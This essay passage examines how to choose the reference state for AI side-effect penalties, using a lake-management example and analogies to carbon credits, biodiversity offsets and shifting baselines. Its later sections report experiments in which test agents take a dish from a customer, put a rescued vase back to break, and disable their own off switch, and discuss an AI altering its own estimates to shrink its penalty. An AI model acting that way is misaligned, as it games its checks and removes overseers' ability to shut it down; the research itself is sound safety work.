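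Probst and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received 972 million carbon credits. They estimate that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission reductions. The share was 11% for efficient cookstoves, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for destroying the industrial gas HFC-23. For Chinese wind farms and American forest management, the studies found no statistically significant effect, which the reviewers counted as zero. This is harsh because a study can miss a small effect, but a modest allowance for such effects would still leave most of the credits unsupported.

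Biodiversity offsets also reward pessimistic forecasts. Under some schemes, a developer who clears 10 hectares of woodland can make up for it by protecting woodland elsewhere that would otherwise have disappeared. If unprotected woodland shrinks by 1% a year, protecting 100 hectares for twenty years saves about 18 hectares, so the developer has to protect about 55 hectares to save 10. If the developer persuades the regulator that the decline is 4% a year, protecting about 18 hectares is enough. If that rate is too high, the offset saves less woodland than the developer cleared, and the region has a net loss that the accounts don't show.

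### Waste made to be destroyed

A forest developer can misdescribe what would have happened without the project. Some chemical plants could go further and produce more of the gas they earned credits for destroying. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, plants could earn credits by destroying it, on the assumption that they would otherwise have made the same amount and let it escape. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction below €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008. At those prices, plants could profit from making extra HFC-23 and destroying it.

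Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Russian plants that destroyed the greenhouse gases HFC-23 and SF6. At one plant in Perm, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 production before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* (2015). Output of useful products did not rise to match. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits.

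The timing is also suspicious. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to record levels. But Kollmuss told The Daily Star, in *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, that researchers cannot prove fraud and can only point to the facts.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an earlier study by Schneider, found a similar pattern in a sister scheme for developing countries. Plants there produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. A later study, which Carbon Pulse describes, found that some plants in that scheme had received too many credits and others too few, and that the errors may have cancelled out overall. That would limit the harm to the atmosphere, but it wouldn't make the forecast for any particular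 plant reliable.

An owner at the lake could do the same thing if the authority paid for every tonne of algae the AI removed. The cheapest way to earn more would be to let fertiliser run into the water.

### Taking the forecast away from the seller

Bringing in outsiders doesn't guarantee an independent forecast. Verra's projects had accredited outside auditors, but Swinfield and colleagues note that certification bodies, like developers, had a financial interest in issuing more credits. The Russian plants operated under a scheme that let the host country approve projects without international review. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, concluded that this oversight was not enough and that about three quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent reductions beyond what would have happened anyway.

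Under two newer sets of rules, VM0048 (Verra's replacement for the old forest methods) and a separate standard called ART TREES, the forecast starts from average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over five or six years. Data providers with no stake in the number of credits do the calculation, and developers no longer choose the reference area. Swinfield and colleagues welcome these changes but consider them insufficient, because the forecast still assumes that the future will resemble the past. In jurisdictions without a scheme, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. Governments may also be more likely to sign up when they expect deforestation to fall anyway. VM0048 still allows individual projects inside a jurisdiction to use the kind of spatial modelling that went wrong before.

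Honest and independent forecasters can also disagree. Two research groups evaluated the same 26 forest projects. Probst and colleagues calculate that 10.5% of the credits were real based on one group's results and 18.5% based on the other's. Both groups found that most credits were unsupported, but their estimates for individual projects were only moderately correlated. If one good ecologist puts the lake at 24 without the AI and another puts it at 32, their disagreement is larger than a permitted deviation of 5.

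Swinfield and colleagues would issue credits only after comparing a project with matched areas over the same period. This approach handles unexpected events well. If the authority fixes a forecast of 30 and a drought then cuts the stock to 20, an AI that did nothing fails the test. If the authority instead fixes the method for choosing similar lakes and counts their fish later, the drought lowers those counts too. Neither the owner nor the authority can pick a convenient number after seeing the result.

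But the owner could poison the other lakes. West and colleagues raise a similar worry about forests, where someone might deliberately degrade the comparison areas to make a project look better. Loggers kept out of a project may also move to the comparison areas of their own accord. Some places have no good match, and a long project can outlast its comparison areas. In their earlier study of Brazil, West and colleagues also note that investors would find it harder to predict how many credits they would get, which may be partly why the market preferred forecasts made in advance.

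When uncertainty remains, regulators can choose a cautious figure. This seems to have worked for nitric acid plants that cut nitrous oxide emissions. Probst and colleagues report that a revised method probably credits these plants with less than they achieve. Caution is easy to define there, because crediting a plant too little doesn't harm the climate. At the lake, a cautious authority that thinks the stock without the AI could be anywhere from 20 to 30 would use 30. If the true figure is 20, an AI that does nothing ends up 10 below the reference and fails. It then has a reason to start managing the fish, which the never-deployed reference was supposed to prevent.

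### When the AI makes the forecast

In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI calculates the penalty using its own probability estimates, which they list as a known issue. If the AI altered the part of itself that makes those estimates, the penalty might change too. An AI that came to believe the lake would hold 15 units without the AI could leave 15 and calculate that it had no impact.

They suggest that an AI that cares about low impact should want its future versions to care too, so it should reject a change that would let those versions do more damage. But they don't find this argument fully convincing. They advise designers to define the estimates abstractly rather than as the output of a particular box, since an AI could tamper with the box. Even then, changing how the AI processes its data before making an estimate might change the penalty.

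*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, the scheme that writes the null action into the contract, deals with a narrower problem than the forecast. Its author, Hao-Hsuan Chen, pairs each action with a safe default before the agent starts work. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for a trade is a simulated trade. The agent then pays a toll for each action:

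toll = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default

Suppose a trade has a risk of 9 and a simulated trade has a risk of 2. The toll is the difference, 7. An operator who could choose the default after seeing these numbers might say that the agent would otherwise have made a slightly smaller trade with a risk of 8, which would reduce the toll to 1. The contract forbids this. The agent also has a fixed budget for tolls. When a cautious estimate of the next toll exceeds the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a human.

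*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* also sets the toll at zero when an action lowers risk. The operator gets no payment, so it can't make money by predicting disaster without the agent, as a forest developer can. Chen also proves that splitting one action into many small ones doesn't reduce the total toll if they all fall under the same account. An operator could still reduce the toll by routing them through a second company or another agent, unless the contract links the accounts.

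The contract specifies what the agent would have done, but someone still has to estimate what would have followed, using a simulator, a causal model or past records. An operator who controls that estimate can raise the estimated risk of the safe default until the toll disappears. At the lake, the contract could define "off" as leaving the sluice gates on last year's schedule, but the owner's consultant could still say that this schedule would have left 20 units of fish.

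## What if the reference is the world on the day the AI was deployed?

If the authority compares the lake with its state on the day the AI started work, it hardly needs a forecaster. Its staff count 50 units of fish that day, count again ten years later and subtract. Ecologists would agree much more closely about a lake they could all sample than about how it would have fared without the AI, and the owner's consultant would have little room to skew the result. But this works only for what somebody measured at the time. If nobody counted the crayfish on deployment day, people will later have to guess how many there were.

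A better argument for this reference than convenience is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care and goes around the vase.

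The algorithm considers many sets of preferences that Alice might have. For each set, it simulates how she would have behaved between some earlier time and the robot's arrival, on the assumption that she usually picks the better action but sometimes slips. It then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the room as the robot found it:

P(room as found | preferences) = sum of P(past | preferences) over all pasts that end in that room

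The algorithm picks the preferences that make this sum largest, and the robot weighs them against its instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless Alice would break the vase on 60% of her walks across the room and a careful Alice on 1%. If she is careful, the vase is about 2.5 times as likely to be unbroken after one walk and more than 8,000 times as likely after ten. The longer something fragile has survived around people, the stronger the evidence that they want to keep it.

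This treats the starting state as evidence of what people want, rather than as something the AI has to preserve. In another test, the robot had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. A robot that tried to keep everything as it was would have left those apples on the trees.

Shah and colleagues also tested that simpler robot, which they penalised for any difference from the room as the robot found it. It spared the vase, but when they added a toy train running along a track, the robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. The preference-inferring robot left the train alone, because Alice had evidently kept it in working order and its exact position at any moment was no evidence of what she wanted.

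The tests used small simulated rooms, and the researchers gave the algorithm a model of how objects behave and a list of features to look at. Even so, it sometimes did worse than the crude penalty. When the algorithm was given Alice's starting point and the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the unbroken vase was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked straight through it. This didn't happen when her starting point was left uncertain, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

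Shah and colleagues mention a limitation that matters more outdoors. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. It would miss much of what people value about a lake for the same reason.

The lake also has more than one party in Alice's role. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) restates the method by treating the state a robot finds as if people had chosen it from all the possible states. But nobody chose a stock of 50, which resulted from separate choices by the anglers, the farmers upstream and the power company.

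### Keeping a thing because it is there

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a reason for keeping things that doesn't depend on anybody having arranged them well. He defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He points out that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it, and that they can also value it because of its special relation to them. Suppose an AI could replace a town's old stone bridge with one that is safer, wider and more beautiful. If only the amount of value counted, the AI should replace the bridge as soon as the improvement exceeded the cost. On Cohen's view, the town would still have a reason to keep the bridge it has.

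The bias is not absolute, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay. A large enough improvement could therefore justify replacing the bridge. In an AI's reward, the bias would be a weighted penalty rather than a ban.

Philosophers disagree about where this reason comes from, and an AI would protect different things depending on who is right. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces it to the pain of losing things people are attached to, including things of no particular value. An AI that followed Quigley would take great care over a shabby bench that someone sits on every morning, but would have no such reason to spare a marsh that nobody knows about. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), people who want to maximise value can explain many of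 Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The old bridge might then be worth more than the new one.

None of these views supports keeping everything as it was on deployment day. Cohen wants to keep valuable things, but a penalty on every measured difference would also discourage the AI from removing the sewage outfall.

### When every change counts

The world keeps changing after deployment day. Suppose an AI manages a village for ten years. In that time children grow up, an oak spreads over the school roof, old people die and the baker sells the shop. All of these are differences from the reference, and an AI penalized for them has a reason to prevent them.

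Changes that result from other people's choices also count as deviations. In a well-known simulation, an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. Suppose the town at the lake bans nets in the third year and the stock starts climbing towards 70. Reaching 70 would be a deviation of 20, and an AI that controls the water could reduce the deviation by drying out the spawning grounds.

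Counting only the changes the AI caused would fix this, but it would again require forecasting what would have happened without the AI. Designers could instead protect a short list of things, such as the bridge and the drinking water, and let everything else vary. That avoids the forecast, but the AI is then free to change anything they forgot to list.

People may also favour the present state for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the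 other group's. It's unlikely that most customers in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If people think it would be bad to raise some quantity and also bad to lower it, they need to explain why its present value is better than the values on either side. Most quantities could take many values, but only a few of those can be better than the values near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were already one of the few.

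Bostrom and Ord accept that there are legitimate ways to pass the reversal test. The burden of switching can outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, and a change may carry more risk than promise. But someone who thinks that both 40 and 60 units of fish would be worse than 50 would have trouble explaining why the best number was the one the staff found on the day the AI was deployed.

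Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, answers the test on Cohen's behalf. The test requires a reason, and some good reasons exist only because a thing already exists. Suppose the town rejects both a wider bridge and a narrower one. It would have to pull down the old bridge to build either, so its preference for the present width is no coincidence. If the bridge had been built wider, the town would have the same reason to keep the wider one. For Nebel, the reason is the value of the thing that would be lost, not the mere fact that it is the status quo.

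I think that defence works well for the bridge but poorly for the fish count. Raising the stock from 50 to 60 destroys nothing, and most of the fish alive on deployment day will be dead in ten years whatever the AI does.

Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version of the test. A poison gets into the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, so doctors offset it with a treatment that raises intelligence permanently. Years later the poison is about to clear, which will leave people cleverer than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to keep intelligence where it was. Bostrom and Ord use the story to argue for enhancing intelligence, but the same reasoning applies to the lake. Suppose a disease threatens the fish, and the AI holds the stock at 50 by releasing a strain that breeds faster. When the disease dies out, the stock is about to rise to 65. Under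 the deployment-day reference, the AI has a reason to kill 15 units of healthy fish, which Cohen would presumably also oppose.

In the story, "status quo" can mean either the present value or what happens if nobody intervenes. People tend to want the first when things are about to get worse and the second when things are about to get better. This suggests that they care about the fish rather than either reference.

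### Clearing the site before the count

An owner who knows the date in advance can change the world before that date. If the authority announces in January that it will count the fish in June and allow a deviation of 5, the power company has five months to reduce the stock to 35. The AI can then leave 30 fish and still comply.

English planning law deals with the same trick. According to the government's guidance, *Biodiversity net gain*, developers must, with some exceptions, deliver at least 10% more biodiversity than the site had before. They measure it in units based on the type, size and condition of the habitat, normally as it stands on the date of the planning application. A developer with a meadow worth 20 units therefore has to deliver 22. If the developer could first clear the meadow until it was worth 5, 5.5 would be enough.

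The legislation, *Biodiversity gain in England* (2024), blocks this by moving the reference to an earlier date. If somebody has lowered a site's value since 30 January 2020 through activities without planning permission, the reference is its value immediately before those activities. Parliament passed the underlying act in 2021, and the 10% duty covers only applications made since 12 February 2024, so nobody could have read the finished law and then lowered a site's value before the cutoff. For work done under an existing planning permission, a similar rule has applied since 25 August 2023.

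If no record of the meadow survives, as a developer might also hope, planners have to use the highest value that the available evidence reasonably supports. According to its *Biodiversity Net Gain*, East Devon District Council looks for aerial images and other photographs, and scores the lost habitat's condition as "good" if it finds nothing to the contrary.

Even this rule requires a small forecast, because it applies only if the activities left the site's value lower than it would otherwise have been. Somebody may therefore have to judge what the meadow would be like now if nobody had touched it. The rule also doesn't cover sites that owners cleared before 2020. According to DHA Planning, a consultancy, developments on 0.2 hectares or less have generally been exempt from the whole scheme since 6 August 2026, unless they would harm priority habitat.

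American landowners had more opportunity to act first. The Endangered Species Act forbids them to damage habitat where a protected species lives, but they may fell a suitable forest that the species hasn't reached yet. In North Carolina, the species was the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites estimates that providing for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

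Lueck and Michael compared what happened to 1,199 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. A 50-year-old stand with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had an estimated 44.1% chance of being felled. With 171 colonies in that radius, the chance was 50.9%. Owners near many colonies also felled their trees up to 3.3 years younger on average than owners near few. Lueck and Michael think a small number of owners probably made large changes. One of these owners, Ben Cone, went from felling his pines at 80 years to felling them at 40.

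They estimate that owners felled between 5,090 and 15,144 acres early, enough for 25 to 76 colonies in ideal conditions. The lowest figure is based on colonies within five miles, which had no statistically significant effect. Colonies within ten and fifteen miles did have a significant effect, and the estimates based on them are at least 12,787 acres. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, counts this study among four that found landowners working against habitat because of the Act.

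These owners were trying to act before a bird arrived, not before a set date, but Lueck and Michael also mention landowners who rushed to act before new rules. After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. An authority that wants a count at the lake unaffected by such a rush should therefore use one from before anybody knew about the AI, if it has one.

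### Six versions, each within the limit

The owner can also change the reference date after deployment by replacing the AI. Suppose the authority counts the fish honestly and allows each version a deviation of 5 units. The first version starts with 50 units and leaves 45. The second starts with 45 and leaves 40. By the time the sixth version is replaced, the stock is down to 20. All six versions have complied, but the lake has lost 30 units under a rule that seemed to allow a loss of 5.

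The reference can reset without anyone planning it. Companies replace and update AI systems for ordinary reasons, and unless the authority has defined "deployment", every update might count as a new deployment. A check that compares a computer's files before and after each task resets the reference with every task.

Resetting has one advantage, in that it weakens the AI's reason to freeze the world. A version that starts from 35 has no reason to restore the stock to 50. But the lake was declining anyway. If the six versions served for ten years in total, the stock would have fallen from 50 to 30 in that time without any AI. The rule detects neither that loss of 20 units nor the further 10 that the AIs caused.

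Fisheries scientists have made the same mistake. Daniel Pauly (1995) argued in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same, so each one sees only a modest part of the total loss.

Later research supports him. For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Some difference was inevitable, because older people have had longer to watch things disappear. It is more telling that few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been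 common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguish this loss of knowledge between generations from a second kind, in which people forget changes they lived through. They found signs of both when they asked people in Yorkshire about local birds.

At the lake, the two kinds of resetting would reinforce each other. The staff who remember 50 units retire, and their successors approve the sixth version's reference of 25 because the lake has looked like that for as long as they have worked there. An AI that infers preferences from the state of the world could make the same error. Shah and colleagues' algorithm assumes that people produced the observed state. If the sixth version used that algorithm, it could mistake what the previous five versions did for what the town wants.

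### A date that never moves

The authority could keep the first count permanently and apply the limit of 5 to all the versions together. English planning law does something similar for large developments built in phases. *Biodiversity net gain* explains that once planners have approved the overall plan, the site's original value stays fixed for that planning permission, however long the phases take. At the lake, the first version would already have used up the whole allowance, leaving none for the second.

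Unlike a building project, though, an AI's management of a lake might never end. If the fish stock would keep falling at the same rate, an idle AI's deviation of 20 after ten years would become 40 after twenty, so its reason to intervene grows every year. If the climate warms until the lake no longer suits the fish, the AI would have to chill the water or restock it indefinitely to stay within the limit. The date also binds people who had no part in choosing it. If a town's residents want more reeds and fewer fish fifty years from now, the AI would still be judged against the count their grandparents made.

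The authority could let the reference move but not let the owner decide when. It would keep the first count on record, change the working reference only by a public decision, and publish two figures whenever a new version takes over: the change since the last version started and the change since the first version started. When the fifth version retired, the two figures would be 5 and 25. The second figure would be hard to overlook, but to know how much of the loss the AIs had caused, the authority would still need to estimate what the lake would have been like without them.

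## How did test agents behave under these references?

In early experiments between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested how learning agents behaved under several of these references in small simulated worlds. Most of the worlds were grids with a few dozen possible states, and the agents had little in common with the AI systems companies deploy today. But in a small world, researchers can keep the task and the penalty the same, change only the reference state, and see what difference it makes.

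Krakovna and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. Their agents used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation and corrects the table with experience. Each agent had 10,000 attempts at a task. It acted at random at first, did so less and less often, and relied on its table alone for the last 1,000 attempts. The researchers used a score that the agents never saw, with 1 for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for the behaviour they feared. They averaged the results for each type of penalty over 20 runs with different random seeds.

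The experiments combined each of three references with three kinds of deviation measure. The references were the deployment-day reference, the never-deployed reference in its "on but idle" form, and a newer step-by-step reference, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Unreachability is how hard it would be for the agent to get from the actual state to the reference state. Relative reachability is how much harder states have become to reach than they would be from the reference, averaged over all possible states. Attainable utility is the change in how well the agent could achieve a set of arbitrary goals. Some versions counted only losses, while others also counted gains. Some considered how long it would take to reach a state, and others only whether the agent could ever reach it.

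### Sushi and vases

| Reference | Sushi task | Vase task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Deployment-day | Two of the three measures score 0 | All measures do well |
| Never-deployed (idle) | All measures do well | Five of eight versions score 0 |
| Step-by-step | All measures do well | All measures do well |

In the sushi task, a conveyor belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Under the deployment-day reference, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. Removing the dish avoids a higher penalty, because once the dish is eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it.

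Two of the three measures made the agent behave much worse than an agent with no penalty, which scored 0.8. Unreachability was the exception, but only because it had no effect. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and gave it no reason to prefer one action to another.

The vase task has a similar belt, but it carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation under the never-deployed reference. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step of deviation and 15 steps remain after the rescue. It loses 15 points if it leaves the vase safe, but perhaps only 3 if it puts the vase back on the belt to break. It keeps the reward either way. In the experiment, many agents rescued the vase,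 collected the reward and then put the vase back, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

Two versions avoided offsetting because they counted only permanent losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these versions didn't penalize it, and the agent had nothing to offset. When attainable utility counted only losses, it avoided offsetting some of the time, probably because the learning hadn't settled. An owner who also wants to discourage reversible changes can't use the versions that reliably avoided offsetting.

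The scores of 0 are stronger evidence than the scores near 1. For each type of penalty, the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. A 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights prevented the bad behaviour. A score near 1 means that at least one weight worked, but an owner choosing a weight in practice couldn't see the hidden score. The agents also had a perfect model of what would have happened if they had done nothing, so the experiment leaves out the forecasting problem. Krakovna and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept and say there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered.

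In another task, the agent could disable its own off switch. Under the never-deployed reference, agents disabled it when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but left it alone when these measures also counted gains. Disabling the switch lets the agent do more than it could if it were shut down, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it. This is a drawback of counting only losses, which had seemed attractive in the lake example. Counting gains has a drawback too, since it discourages the agent from improving anything.

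### One step at a time

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the step-by-step reference, which Naiff and Goel call the future inaction baseline. At every step, the agent takes the world as it is, including the results of its own earlier actions, and compares what it is about to do with doing nothing. The basic penalty for an action is:

penalty = sum over goals of |value if the agent acts − value if it does nothing|

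The "value" is how well the agent could achieve that goal afterwards. The main experiments used 30 randomly generated goals unrelated to the task. The idea is that wrecking something usually changes how well the agent could achieve many goals, including ones people care about but forgot to mention.

This reference removes the reason for offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts from a world where the vase is safe. The agent receives one penalty for the rescue and would receive another for putting the vase back. It also has no incentive to interfere, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

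Turner and colleagues changed one part of their design at a time and ran each version on five tasks. The version with the deployment-day reference blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. The version with the never-deployed reference put a rescued vase back on the belt. The step-by-step version passed all five tasks, but its agents had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled its off switch.

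Results on the off-switch task can also depend heavily on details. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone under the deployment-day reference, whereas Turner and colleagues' agents disabled it in the same small world.

A simple step-by-step comparison misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it is about to hit the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the breakage is part of the reference and the agent is not penalized.

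The usual fix is to simulate how the world would continue. When the agent drops the vase, it runs two simulations, one from the world in which it let go and one from the world in which it didn't, and does nothing further in either. The vase breaks only in the first, and the agent is penalized for the difference straight away. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later moments, giving distant ones less weight, so that the penalty also covers harm that happens after any fixed cut-off.

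An off-switch example from Turner and colleagues shows how much the simulations can matter. An agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only goal in the penalty is to stay on. With the discount factor used in their experiments, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing these values directly gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. If the agent instead simulates a future in which it keeps doing nothing, it shuts down in that future, and the penalty for disabling the switch is close to 250.

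### The open door and the red light

Simulations don't prevent every delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door, because in the simulation it does nothing more after opening it. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

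The same thing can happen with a self-driving car. Suppose the car accelerates from a standstill and will then hold its speed unless the AI intervenes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The AI is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the car hits the pedestrian by default, so braking counts as a departure from the reference. The never-deployed reference handles both cases correctly because in it the car is still parked and the front door is still shut, so a collision or a broken vase would count against the AI.

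In both examples, the AI is penalized for the harm before it has decided whether to cause it. An AI that always meant to close the door is penalized for a vase it will never break, and one that leaves the door open gets no additional penalty. Lindner and colleagues point to a related fault. If an agent jumps, the simulation assumes it can do nothing to prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own plan instead of inaction. An agent that planned to close the door would then not be penalized for the vase, but once it was outside, it would still have no reason to close the door.

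Delegation is another weakness. Naiff and Goel explain that some of these penalties measure only what the AI itself can do, so they can miss what another agent does on its behalf.

### A formal test for interference

Because of the door problem, Krakovna and colleagues returned to the never-deployed reference in 2020. They also gave the first formal definition of an interference incentive in this line of work. It starts by removing the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra reward that designers add to prevent side effects. Let W be the total that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) then earns from the starting state, with later amounts discounted. Let π′ be the default policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if and only if some other policy π earns more:

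W(π) > W(π′)

This is the do-nothing test written as an inequality.

They then designed an extra reward that passes the test in some worlds. They reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore earns a bonus for possible future tasks it could still complete, where each task is to reach a particular state. A task that would take the agent N steps is worth γ^N, where γ is slightly less than 1, so tasks it could complete sooner are worth more.

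This bonus by itself encourages interference. A two-state example in the paper works like a dish that is either uneaten or eaten. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the dish, and future tasks that need an uneaten dish become impossible. Holding on to the dish keeps both kinds of task possible. With γ at 0.99, holding on to it earns more unless tasks that need the eaten dish are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the uneaten one.

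To remove this incentive, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. A future task now pays only once both agents have completed it, so its value is:

γ^max(N, N′)

Here N′ is the number of steps the idle agent would need. If the idle agent would need 5 steps, the real agent gains nothing by being able to finish in 3, and loses something if it needs 8. If the idle agent could never complete the task because the customer has eaten the sushi, the task is worth nothing, and the real agent has no reason to save the dish. Since the larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, no policy can earn more than doing nothing.

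The proof covers only deterministic worlds, where the same actions always have the same results. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person break the vase in those cases, but shouldn't break it itself in the other 90%. Averaging over the two outcomes doesn't distinguish these cases. The agent would have to compare its world with one where it did nothing and chance events turned out the same way. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but it's unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

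In the sushi task, agents that calculated the bonus exactly interfered once per episode without the idle comparison and never with it. The researchers also trained a small neural network to estimate the bonus, since exact calculation quickly requires too much computation. With the network, agents interfered 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 times with it. The proof doesn't rule out these remaining interferences, because it applies to the exact bonus, which the network only approximates.

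The network was less reliable at preventing side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes, agents with no bonus pushed all three into positions they couldn't retrieve them from. Agents with the network's estimate still did this to about one box per episode. The exact method ran out of memory on this puzzle, which is far simpler than a lake.

### Which effects should an AI undo?

The never-deployed reference gives the agent a reason to close the front door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Both actions offset the effects of something the agent did earlier, but people want only the first. The step-by-step reference gives the agent no reason to do either.

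Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the objective. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, and nobody wanted the wind to come in. But the objective of taking the vase off the belt was to keep it from breaking. They propose to keep the never-deployed reference and use the task reward to prevent the agent from undoing the rescue. Instead of a single reward for the rescue, the agent would receive a reward for every step during which the vase is intact, and would lose those later rewards if it put the vase back.

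Lindner and colleagues raise several objections. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the harm the finished work does. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion. For example, an AI that runs a power station earns its reward bit by bit, and no single state counts as "done". Finally, an agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

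Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would have to leave alone anything that the completed task causes, but could undo other effects of its actions. This gives the right answers in both examples. The vase survives because it's off the belt, so the agent mustn't break it. The draught comes from the open door whether or not the agent reaches the shop, so the agent may close the door. The method requires somebody to have the graph, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal.

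The graph also seems unable to separate the good consequences of a task from the bad ones. Suppose the AI at the lake has to raise the water to a certain level for the turbines, and the higher water floods the nests along the shore. Completing the task causes both the extra power and the flooding, so the AI would have to leave both alone. To tell them apart, it would need to know why the authority wanted the water raised, which the graph doesn't show. The AI should preserve the effects that were the reason for the task and undo the others if it can do so without defeating that reason.

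Designers could also use timing as a rough substitute for reasons. Naiff and Goel discuss letting the agent choose a plan for a limited period and comparing the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to shut a door it opened a minute ago, but not to reverse something from last year. The comparison would still miss harm that occurs after the period ends.

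Another possibility is to restart the never-deployed comparison whenever the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase would become part of the new reference as soon as the agent was rewarded for saving it, while the front door would still count as the agent's doing until the agent reached the shop. This works only if rewards are rare. An AI that earned a reward for every unit of electricity would restart the comparison constantly, which would bring back the faults of the step-by-step reference.

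### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these tests assume that the agent can safely do nothing, which is false for a moving car. The problem is worst for the step-by-step reference, which is based on the AI letting go of the wheel at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, the default is always a crash. An AI that spills coffee all over the seats therefore gets no penalty, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The never-deployed reference avoids this if the car starts out parked, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails in the same way if the AI takes over from a human driver at full speed.

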